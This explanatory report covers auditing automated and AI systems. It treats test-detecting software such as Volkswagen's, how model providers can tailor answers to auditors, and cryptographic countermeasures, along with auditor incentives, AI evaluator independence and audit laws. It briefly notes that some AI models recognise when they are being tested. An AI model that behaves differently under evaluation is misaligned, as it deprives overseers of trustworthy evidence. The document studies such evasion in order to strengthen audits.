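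## When the auditee can tailor its answers to the auditor

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but in normal driving some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm health.

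The emissions test was easy to recognise because it always followed the same procedure. According to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software's inputs included the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure".

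Outsiders found the discrepancy by testing cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to examine three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes how they measured the exhaust with portable equipment on routes in California, and drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also went through laboratory tests at the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state regulator. The project received about $69,000 in funding, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

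On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The measurements did not explain the discrepancy. Regulators found the software responsible after the results raised questions, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

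Online services can also tailor what they show an auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta reportedly tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators would have seen fewer scams even though Meta was not systematically filtering them out.

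### A formal definition of audit manipulation

A company can manipulate an audit while it is under way, as Volkswagen did with software that behaved differently during emissions tests, or it can answer the auditor honestly and change its system afterwards. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) defines mathematically what it would take to rule out harmful changes made after an audit.

Let h be the model during the audit and h(x) its answer to a case x, such as high or low priority for a patient. The auditor submits a set of cases, S. Afterwards, the company may switch to any model h′ of the type it uses, provided that

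h′(x) = h(x) for every case x in S.

The auditee has to keep its answers the same for S, the set of cases the auditor has already submitted, because the auditor could submit S again and notice a difference. It can change its answers to all other cases as far as its type of model allows.

Yan and Zhang audit the disparity μ, one group's share of positive answers minus the other's. An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if the auditor's estimate is no more than ε from μ(h′) for every model h′ the company could switch to. This definition covers the worst a company could do on purpose, not just ordinary updates that happen to make a finding false.

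A random sample can be accurate and still fail this requirement. Suppose there are 2,000 possible cases of patients who need an interpreter (the hospital figures in this section are invented). The auditor submits 1,000 of them at random, and 200 get high priority. The estimate of 20% is probably within 2 percentage points of the true share. But if the supplier's model is flexible enough, the supplier can later change how it ranks the other 1,000 cases. Giving them all low priority would reduce the true share to 10%, and giving them all high priority would raise it to 60%. Either version would pass if the auditor repeated the original queries.

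### Active auditing

Yan and Zhang propose active auditing, in which each answer helps the auditor choose the next query. The auditor must know what type of model the supplier uses. Suppose the supplier's system gives high priority to every patient whose risk score reaches a whole-number cut-off from 1 to 100. The auditor first submits a patient with a score of 50. If this patient gets high priority, the cut-off is 50 or lower, and the auditor tries 25 next. After at most seven queries, only one cut-off is possible, and the supplier can't move it without contradicting an earlier answer.

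For more complicated models, the auditor keeps track of every model that fits the answers so far and calculates the highest and lowest disparity among them. Once these are no more than 2ε apart, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint. Until then, the auditor chooses each query to minimize the worst-case number of further queries. No deterministic method can guarantee fewer queries.

Yan and Zhang also prove that even approximating this number takes too long for large classes of models, so they offer a faster method. The auditor trains a guess at the company's model and looks for queries that will either refute the guess or leave only models with nearly the same disparity. This method takes more queries, and the auditor has to train models repeatedly.

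Even with the best method, a manipulation-proof audit can require many queries. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples, a small, fixed number of random queries is enough to estimate the disparity to within 25 points nine times out of ten, but a manipulation-proof audit needs a number of queries proportional to the number of possible cases, which could be millions.

Researchers have continued to develop active auditing. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) uses it for language models that return a score, such as a toxicity rating for a text, and gives a range for the disparity rather than a single figure. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) addresses companies' fear that an auditor could reconstruct their model from its answers. In its method, each query contains one case from every group, and the auditor never sees the answer to an individual case.

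### Models that can fit any data

Active auditing works in the cut-off example because one answer rules out many models. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider models so flexible that they can give any combination of answers. An answer about one patient then says nothing about the next, and the range of disparities that remain possible after the audit has the width

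W = 2 − (s₁ + s₀)

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of each group's possible cases that the auditor submitted. The disparity can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so a width of 2 means that the auditor can't rule out anything. Submitting 10% of the cases in each group reduces the width only to 1.8. To reduce it to 0.1, the auditor would have to submit 95% of all possible cases.

The formula contains only the number of cases from each group, so it makes no difference which cases the auditor picks. A random sample gives the same protection as the best active audit of the same size.

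Few real models can fit every possible case, but Godinot and colleagues (2024) extend the result to models that can match any answers on a set as large as the audit and still be accurate elsewhere, as many large models can. They also tested four types of model, in 500 configurations, on data about students, criminal defendants and people's incomes. Each audit covered 10% of the cases. On the income data, which covered 22,268 people, simple linear models left little room for manipulation, but for the most flexible models the range of possible disparities was nearly as wide as it could be. On the data about 395 students, even simple models could be hard to audit. The effect was much weaker on the data about defendants, where none of the models could fit arbitrary answers well.

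This result covers what a company could do, including using models that no company would want. For example, a hospital supplier has little reason to give low priority to every patient who needs an interpreter and high priority to everyone else. The result also doesn't make random sampling a bad way to measure the current disparity.

Choosing queries cleverly is worth the auditor's effort only if the model is simple, and the auditor needs to verify the model's type rather than rely on the supplier's description. If the model is flexible, the auditor does better to return unannounced with a new random sample. A supplier that changed only its answers to queries outside S, the set already audited, would then risk discovery.

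Repeating the old queries is a poor test of self-adaptive software. An honest supplier's system may answer them differently after a legitimate adaptation, while a supplier that manipulates the audit will keep the answers the same. Godinot and colleagues hope their result will persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access.

### Comparing answers with private reference data

A new sample doesn't help if the supplier recognises the auditor's queries and falsifies the answers. It may need to falsify very few. In their 2026 paper, Godinot and colleagues show that the minimum is

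(d − ε) × n

rounded up, where d is the true disparity in the audited cases, ε is now the limit that the company has to meet, and n is the number of audited cases from the smaller group. Suppose the triage system has a disparity of 8 points and the limit is 5. If the auditor submits 400 cases and half of them need an interpreter, the supplier can pass by changing six answers. If only 40 need an interpreter, it can pass by changing two. An auditor should therefore include plenty of cases from the smaller group.

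*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proposes detecting such changes with data the company has never seen. The auditor collects cases whose right answers come from independent sources. In the triage example, these could be patient histories ranked by a panel of clinicians. The auditor then checks whether the system's answers are fair and whether they match the reference answers often enough to be credible. A company that falsifies answers to look fair will usually make more errors.

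The reference data have to be private, because a company that knows the data and the auditor's error threshold can work out a set of answers that passes both checks.

The method also assumes that an honest company's system always makes few enough errors to pass, and that fair answers could pass too. It can't detect manipulation if the reference answers show no disparity, because making the company's answers look fair then brings them closer to the reference answers.

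Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits in which the company saw all the queries before answering any of them. In one task, the model predicted from census data whether people in Minnesota had a job. In others, it recognised features such as a smile in photographs of celebrities. To falsify the answers, the researchers applied four existing methods for making models fairer, but only to the answers the auditor would see. These methods could conceal a disparity of 10 to 20 percentage points, in most cases completely.

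They then varied the size of the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases and counted only manipulation that stayed below the error threshold. For recognising a smile, the disparity a company could conceal fell towards zero as the audit grew. This task is relatively easy, so honest models make similar numbers of errors and the auditor can set a strict threshold. In the other three examples shown, some disparity remained concealable even in large audits.

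Triage is probably more like the difficult tasks. If an honest system disagrees with the clinicians on 60 of 400 cases, the auditor might set the threshold at 80. The supplier could then change the six answers it needs and stay well below the threshold. With a stricter threshold, an honest company could fail. In the experiments, the researchers set the threshold at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained, and a slightly worse model could exceed it.

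### Hiding the audited cases

The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues describes a way to keep the company from learning which answers the auditor checks. The auditor and the company first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The company records its system's answers to all of them in a database and gives the auditor a cryptographic code that makes later changes detectable. The auditor then retrieves the answers to a random selection of cases without the company seeing which ones.

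The technique for this is called private information retrieval. In simplified form, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position of the answer it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The company's computer multiplies the database by the still-encrypted list and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can read. In Godinot and colleagues' measurements, one retrieval took about a millisecond from a 128-kilobyte database and less than four seconds from an 8-gigabyte one.

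Suppose an audit uses 500 cases and the company needs to falsify 10% of the answers. If the company knows which cases these are, it only has to change 50 answers. If the auditor hides them among 10,000 candidates, the company has to change 1,000 answers for an average of 50 to end up in the audit. Even then, at least 50 of the changed answers would be in the audit only about half the time. To be 95% sure of reaching 50, the company would need to change about 1,230.

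Although the company has to falsify twenty times as many answers, the auditor isn't twenty times as likely to notice. To detect falsification, the auditor includes some check cases, for which it already knows the right answer or the answer that an ordinary user gets. The probability that at least one of them exposes the company is

P = 1 − (1 − q × f)ᵏ

where f is the share of answers the company falsified, k is the number of check cases and q is the probability that the company fails to recognise a check case. With 20 check cases and q = 0.8, P is 81% for 50 falsified answers out of 500 and also for 1,000 out of 10,000, because the share is 10% both times. If the company plays safe and changes 1,230 answers, P rises to 87%.

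Godinot and colleagues made seven such comparisons with real datasets. The company concealed half of its disparity, and in the hidden audits it aimed for an 80% chance of passing. The table gives three of the results.

| Data and groups | Share of the smaller group | Changes if the company knows the cases | Changes if the auditor hides them | Detection with 50 check cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
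| Reoffending, by race | 34% | 39 | 156 | 68% if known, 90% if hidden |
| Credit card default, by gender | 40% | 38 | 152 | 20% if known, 36% if hidden |
| Hate speech, by language | 8% | 7 | 26 | 1.5% if known, 2.8% if hidden |

The increase in detection depends on how much of its disparity the company chooses to remove. In all seven comparisons, the number of changes in the hidden audit matches what the company would need to remove its whole disparity from the candidate set. When it knows the cases, it removes only half. A company that accepted roughly an even chance of failing could remove half in the hidden audit too, and the check cases would then be no more likely to expose it than when it knows the cases. Companies that face large penalties might not take that risk.

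Hiding the cases still helps because the company can no longer pass by correcting a handful of answers. But the company knows all the candidates and could prepare false answers for all of them. If the candidates don't resemble the system's real users, even honest answers reveal little about how it treats them. The auditor also needs the power to make the company take part.

The method suits a triage system only if the database records the conditions under which the system gave each answer. A patient's rank may depend on the queue and on the current setting for oxygen readings, so a different answer on a real evening would not necessarily mean that the system had tailored its answers to the auditor.

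### Checking that the audited model is the deployed one

Hidden queries don't prove that the answers in the database come from the system that people actually use. Check cases provide some evidence of this if the auditor gets them as an ordinary user would. For a public service, the auditor can open an account or ask volunteers to help. In the hospital, actors could go through the triage bay like any other patient, but somebody would have to approve this and make sure real patients did not wait longer.

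Cryptography could make the check more complete. The company first makes a commitment, a code that fixes its model without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof then lets the company convince the auditor that it did a calculation correctly with the committed model, without showing the auditor the model or the data. If the company later uses another model, it can't make a valid proof for the original commitment.

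*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) applies this to the answers a system gives while in use. The auditor holds a code for each query and its answer, so the company cannot alter the record. The company then proves that it correctly counted the people and the positive answers in each group, and that the disparity is below the agreed limit. This makes it much harder to prepare special answers for an audit, because the proof covers answers to real users.

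Godinot and colleagues wrote in 2026 that such proofs need the company's active cooperation and can take a great deal of computing power. Secure hardware is another option, but the auditor has to trust its manufacturer, and it isn't practical everywhere. A company could also run its committed model on encrypted queries, so the auditor would not need to share a list of candidates. This is slow and often requires changes to the model's calculations. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues noted in 2025 that cryptographic methods had yet to be adopted.

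A valid proof can also rest on false records. If the triage system records that a patient doesn't need an interpreter when they do, the proof will count that patient in the wrong group. The proof also can't show that the nurse's screen displayed the recorded rank. A self-adaptive system would need a new commitment after each adaptation, covering its settings, stored knowledge and any learned model.

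Volkswagen's cars carried the same software in the laboratory and on the road, and that software recognised when it was being tested. Proving that the audited software was the deployed software would therefore not have exposed the company. Some AI models can also recognise tests, which weakens the evidence from their behaviour during an audit. An auditor who suspects this needs evidence from ordinary use, which for a triage system means the ranks and waiting times of real patients.

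## Paying, choosing and protecting the auditor

An auditor who has found a fault may still have reasons to keep quiet about it. Suppose the hospital pays a firm €40,000 a year to audit the triage system, and the firm hopes for another five years of work. (The hospital figures in this section are invented.) A failing verdict could cost the firm the contract, while a lenient one could ruin it if somebody exposed the truth. In purely financial terms, leniency pays when

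r × F + s > d × L

where F is the fees the auditor hopes to earn in future and r is how much a failing verdict adds to the chance of losing them. Any other gain from leniency is s, such as a bribe or the money saved by not taking measurements. On the other side, d is the chance of exposure and L is the loss it would bring.

With F = €200,000, r = 50%, d = 2%, L = €2 million and no other income at stake, the firm can expect to save €100,000 by being lenient and to lose €40,000. Few auditors would do this calculation, and a biased auditor may sincerely believe in a lenient verdict. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that people deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The formula is still useful because it separates the things a reform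 can change.

### How auditors lose their independence

When the auditee pays the auditor, the auditor's future fees depend on the auditee's goodwill. Duflo and colleagues mention a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

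Letting a hospital choose its auditor can corrupt the audit even if the fee is fixed, because the hospital can pick a certified firm that has never issued a failing verdict. That firm then profits from its reputation for leniency, and an honest failing verdict could drive away its other clients too.

An auditor has more to lose if it also sells the auditee other services. A firm that audits the triage system and also advises the hospital on staffing may earn more from the advice than from the audit. An individual auditor who owns shares in the auditee loses money if a bad report lowers the share price, and one who hopes to work there has a reason not to annoy future colleagues. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, consider shares a particular problem in AI, because some evaluators come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares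 for some time.

An auditor who takes no money from a company may still need access to its models. The company can reward a friendly evaluator with an early version of its next model and make a critical evaluator wait for the public release. Evaluators can work this out for themselves, so the company doesn't have to threaten anyone.

Control over publication has a similar effect. If a company can block a report, its auditors may soften one paragraph to save the rest. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. A company can therefore ask in good faith for a redaction that removes the evidence readers most need.

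The auditee's staff have incentives too. A night nurse may know that the triage system sometimes tries only once to take the oxygen reading. The nurse gains little by telling an auditor and could lose their job. If everyone on the ward stays silent for this reason, even an independent auditor may reach the wrong verdict.

### Enron and the PIP breast implants

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Koivula and Tlaie say that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. This is plausible, but the case doesn't show that the consulting was to blame, because without it Andersen would still have had about $25 million a year in audit fees to lose.

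The auditor of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) did not inspect the company closely enough. PIP, a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, had certified its quality system and visited the factory regularly. But the inspectors announced their visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone beforehand. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

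TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. PIP had chosen and paid TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. An auditor in that position has little reason to do more than the rules require, so it can miss a fraud without taking part in it.

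Scandals like these can't show what the same auditors would have done under different rules, because nobody ran the comparison. In India, researchers did.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants that could cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual system, each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

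Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study.

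Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They took 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
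3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within about two weeks. Auditors knew the probability of these back-checks, but nobody announced the visits.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

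The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, and averaging across pollutants. With the formula as written, an overstatement of one pollutant can offset an understatement of another, so a careless auditor could occasionally score well by luck.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the usual system. Those plants' auditors didn't expect the checks. The table compares the two groups at that time. "Particles" here means suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant.

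| Measure | Usual system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Share of compliant readings in audits minus the share in back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | About 5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations | About 0.09 standard deviations |

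Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for particles, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. The auditors had evidently invented readings that would pass without looking suspiciously low. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and firms that did so reported more violations where the reform applied. The reform therefore didn't work merely by attracting more honest firms. A comparison of how far the same firms understated pollution under each system gave a less precise estimate that was not statistically significant.

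About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured the plants' emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system, mainly because of cleaner waste water. The reform had no clear effect on air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The average fell because the dirtiest plants improved. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's power made up more than 70% of its actions for readings over ten times the limit, but fewer than 10% for readings up to one and a half times the limit. A few very dirty plants under the usual system also enlarge the estimated reduction, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues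 capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

They estimate the reform's cost at around $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

### Why the experiment doesn't isolate one cause

Every plant under the reformed system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they thought some would not work alone.

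The formula at the start of this section helps explain why. Random assignment reduces r to zero, because a plant that dislikes a report can't replace the auditor. Back-checks raise d. A higher fee raises L, because the auditor has more to lose from being disqualified, and a bonus rewards accuracy directly. But an auditor who expects no back-check can take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants choose their auditors, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory tests will be tempted to skip them.

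There is some evidence about individual parts. When the bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the usual system. This suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't assign them at random, and something else could have changed at the start of that year. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the usual system, apparently because they now thought they could be back-checked there too.

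Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the results, because doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than the usual practice, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. A government that copied the central pool without the back-checks couldn't use this experiment to predict the outcome.

### How far the result transfers to software

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply in other sectors. The finding that the same auditors report more honestly under different incentives probably applies more widely than the study's specific procedure.

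Back-checks worked in Gujarat because two teams could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. The typical back-check came 10 days after the audit. The triage system might adapt many times in that period, so a different result wouldn't prove that the first auditor had lied. The second team would need a saved copy of the system and its settings, or the original logs. It could then recount the patients who waited more than 10 minutes for an oxygen reading. A judgement about whether patients had understood what they consented to would be harder to check, and a bonus for accuracy might lead auditors to avoid such questions.

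Random assignment requires interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms doing the same standard work, whereas few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and some of these specialise in a single risk. A biosecurity expert, for example, might not be able to investigate a triage queue. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's books. Longer assignments would suit self-adaptive software, because an auditor has to know how a system usually changes to notice an unusual change.

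The dirtiest plants also cleaned up because the regulator could have their electricity cut off. A software company that faces no penalty could receive an honest report and carry on as before. Public embarrassment might replace the penalty in some cases, as it seems to have after Gender Shades, but only if the public sees the report.

The effect might not last, even in Gujarat. The experiment ran for two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the people doing the back-checks could eventually collude with the auditors.

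### The case for letting the auditee pay

Charging the audited company seems fairer than charging taxpayers, because the company creates the risk and profits from the product. It is also more dependable than relying on donations, which Koivula and Tlaie consider an unpredictable and insufficient source of funding for AI assessors. A company that wants to find its faults may also know which auditor understands its technology best.

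Reputation can keep a hired auditor honest, because nobody gains much from a favourable report by a firm known for lying. Duflo and colleagues think this works better in markets that a few large firms dominate. In a related study, they found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat. But they add that in recent American history, even very concentrated markets have failed to keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

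Reputation also depends on somebody discovering the auditor's mistakes. A false report about a company's finances may be exposed when the company runs out of money. If a triage system ranks some patients slightly too low, each waits longer, and no comparable event exposes the auditor. Reputation is therefore a weaker defence for software whose harms are spread thinly over many people.

Most of these arguments are about where the money comes from. They don't require the auditee to decide who receives it.

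### Remedies and their costs

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to separate the two decisions. The leading AI companies would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which in mid-2025 meant roughly $10 million to $50 million each. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and an independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding.

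Paying assessors from a shared fund would stop a single company from rewarding a lenient one. It might not stop the companies from doing so together, since they would all contribute and could all prefer lenient assessors. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary contributions, which a company could withdraw after a bad report.

Insurers have a more direct interest in the truth because they pay when something goes wrong. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie trace the German inspection bodies known as TÜV to this association and recommend them as a model. But TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body, comes from the same tradition, so these origins don't guarantee careful inspections.

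For AI, Koivula and Tlaie want insurers to charge companies less if they undergo credible outside assessments. They concede that this is difficult because AI's risks may be global, and that it requires laws assigning responsibility for harm. An insurer would also care mainly about losses it has to cover, so it might pay for an audit that counts patients who die waiting for care but ignores those who wait an extra hour in pain.

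The table compares these remedies with others.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled levy | The auditee's power to reward the auditor with fees | Control over access, and pressure from the companies as a group | Contributions and an organisation to run the fund |
| Assignment by a regulator | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Side payments, and any interest the regulator has in the result | A regulator with enough expertise to match auditors to systems |
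| Payment by insurers | A payer who benefits from a false pass | Harms that the insurer doesn't cover | Liability laws and enough data to price the risk |
| Rotation | Long relationships with one client | Leniency to attract the next client | Each new auditor has to learn the system |
| Cooling-off period before an auditor may join the auditee | Hopes of a job there | Shares and friendships from an earlier job | Fewer people willing to become auditors |
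| Guaranteed publication | Softening a report to get it approved | Weak evidence behind the report | A risk of revealing trade secrets or ways to attack the system |
| Protected staff contact | Fear of punishment for talking to the auditor | Problems that the staff don't know about | More difficulty in protecting and tracing confidential information |

Rotating auditors looks weak on its own. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and auditors there still reported false readings. An audit firm that expects to lose one plant as a client still needs the next plant to hire it. Rotation makes more sense when someone other than the audited company chooses the next auditor, because the new auditor then has no reason to protect the old one's conclusions.

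Cooling-off periods are easiest to justify for people who lead an audit or decide its verdict. If every junior evaluator had to wait two years before joining an AI company, many would probably skip auditing and go straight to a company.

The hospital could combine several of these remedies. Suppliers of triage systems could pay a levy to fund the audits, and a health regulator could assign each supplier an auditor for three years. A second team could then use saved logs to repeat a fifth of the measurements. This would cost less than two full audits, and suppliers would have no say in who examined their systems.

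### Who pays AI's evaluators

METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and that most of its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals. It also refuses donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organization accepts no compensation for its risk assessments.

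These rules protect METR from losing a client's fees, but AI companies give it what it describes as significant free tokens, meaning free use of their models. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company stopped providing them, METR would have to find the money elsewhere or do less. It commits to disclosing any conflicts of interest it can't remove.

Working without payment also makes hiring harder. METR's founder, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, explains that METR must compete with AI companies for staff who understand how those companies train their models. The companies can pay such staff out of revenue, whereas METR has to ask donors for the money. Donors can have preferences too, but METR has many donors, so it depends less on any one.

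Research groups differ on what funding they will accept from AI companies. Epoch AI's *support us* page states that most of its money comes from grants and donations but that some comes from large AI companies such as Google. Epoch AI mainly studies trends in AI and builds tests, so it has less need than an auditor to be independent of the companies. If an audit used one of its tests as a criterion, readers would want to know who had paid for the test.

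Anthropic now says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. As far as its published policies show, METR meets the equity condition, but operational independence is harder to achieve. An evaluator with employee-like access, which METR has at Anthropic, can hardly avoid depending on the company's equipment. The terms on which the company can end that access therefore matter more than who owns the equipment.

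Refusing payment also does not give METR control over what it sees or publishes. Reuters reported that the day before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which Balesni had also worked on. The two sides give very different reasons for the dismissals.

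OpenAI's research leaders said on 9 October that an investigation had found that three safety researchers the company fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that they described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed in a public letter. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group.

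OpenAI was investigating a suspected leak about the design of its models. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to an outside researcher. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, of passing secrets to a news site. Greenblatt denies this. He had helped METR analyse the Hugging Face logs and has since joined its staff.

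Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, and did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a safety proposal with Greenblatt, but says he had permission to discuss it with him and had removed company secrets.

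Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed this access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September, she says, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself and that the unapproved use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

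The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not published what its investigation found, and the researchers have an obvious interest in having their version believed. If one of them did leak a model's design, most companies would have fired that person. Even thezvi, who largely sides with the researchers in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accepts that OpenAI could have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining itself.

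The effect on auditing doesn't depend entirely on OpenAI's motive. Employees who know that the company dismissed METR's main contact, but not which rule he broke, may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. His claim is second-hand, and nobody has published a survey of the staff, but such fear is what one would expect given the incentives.

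The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. It has not done so, and in November it announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. OpenAI also said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which asked it to keep its promise to embed outside assessors and to preserve the ability to monitor its models. The letter, in the excerpt thezvi quotes, also urged the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are."

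Clear rules would protect the company as well as its staff. They could list the information that employees may share with an auditor, name the approved channels and make one person responsible for answering questions quickly. Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies to face penalties if they retaliate. It would also help if someone outside the management, with access to the confidential evidence, reviewed any dismissal of an auditor's contact. In the hospital, the night nurse could then tell the auditor about the oxygen sensor without guessing whether the conversation was allowed, and the hospital could still discipline a nurse who handed over patients' records.

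## Laws that require audits and supervise auditors

A hospital that voluntarily commissions an audit of its triage system can cancel the next one if it dislikes the result. A law can make the audit compulsory, guarantee the auditor's access and attach a penalty to a bad finding. The laws and bills in the table vary widely in how far they do this. Most apply to large online platforms or developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models, so they would not cover the triage system.

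| Law, code or bill | Who needs an audit | What the auditor checks | What follows a bad finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | The company's duties under the Act, and commitments under codes it has joined | A plan of action, or reasons for not acting, within a month |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that signed the code and whose models could pose systemic risks | The model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards | The company reports the results to the EU's AI Office |
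| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion | Differences in selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Publication, whatever the result |
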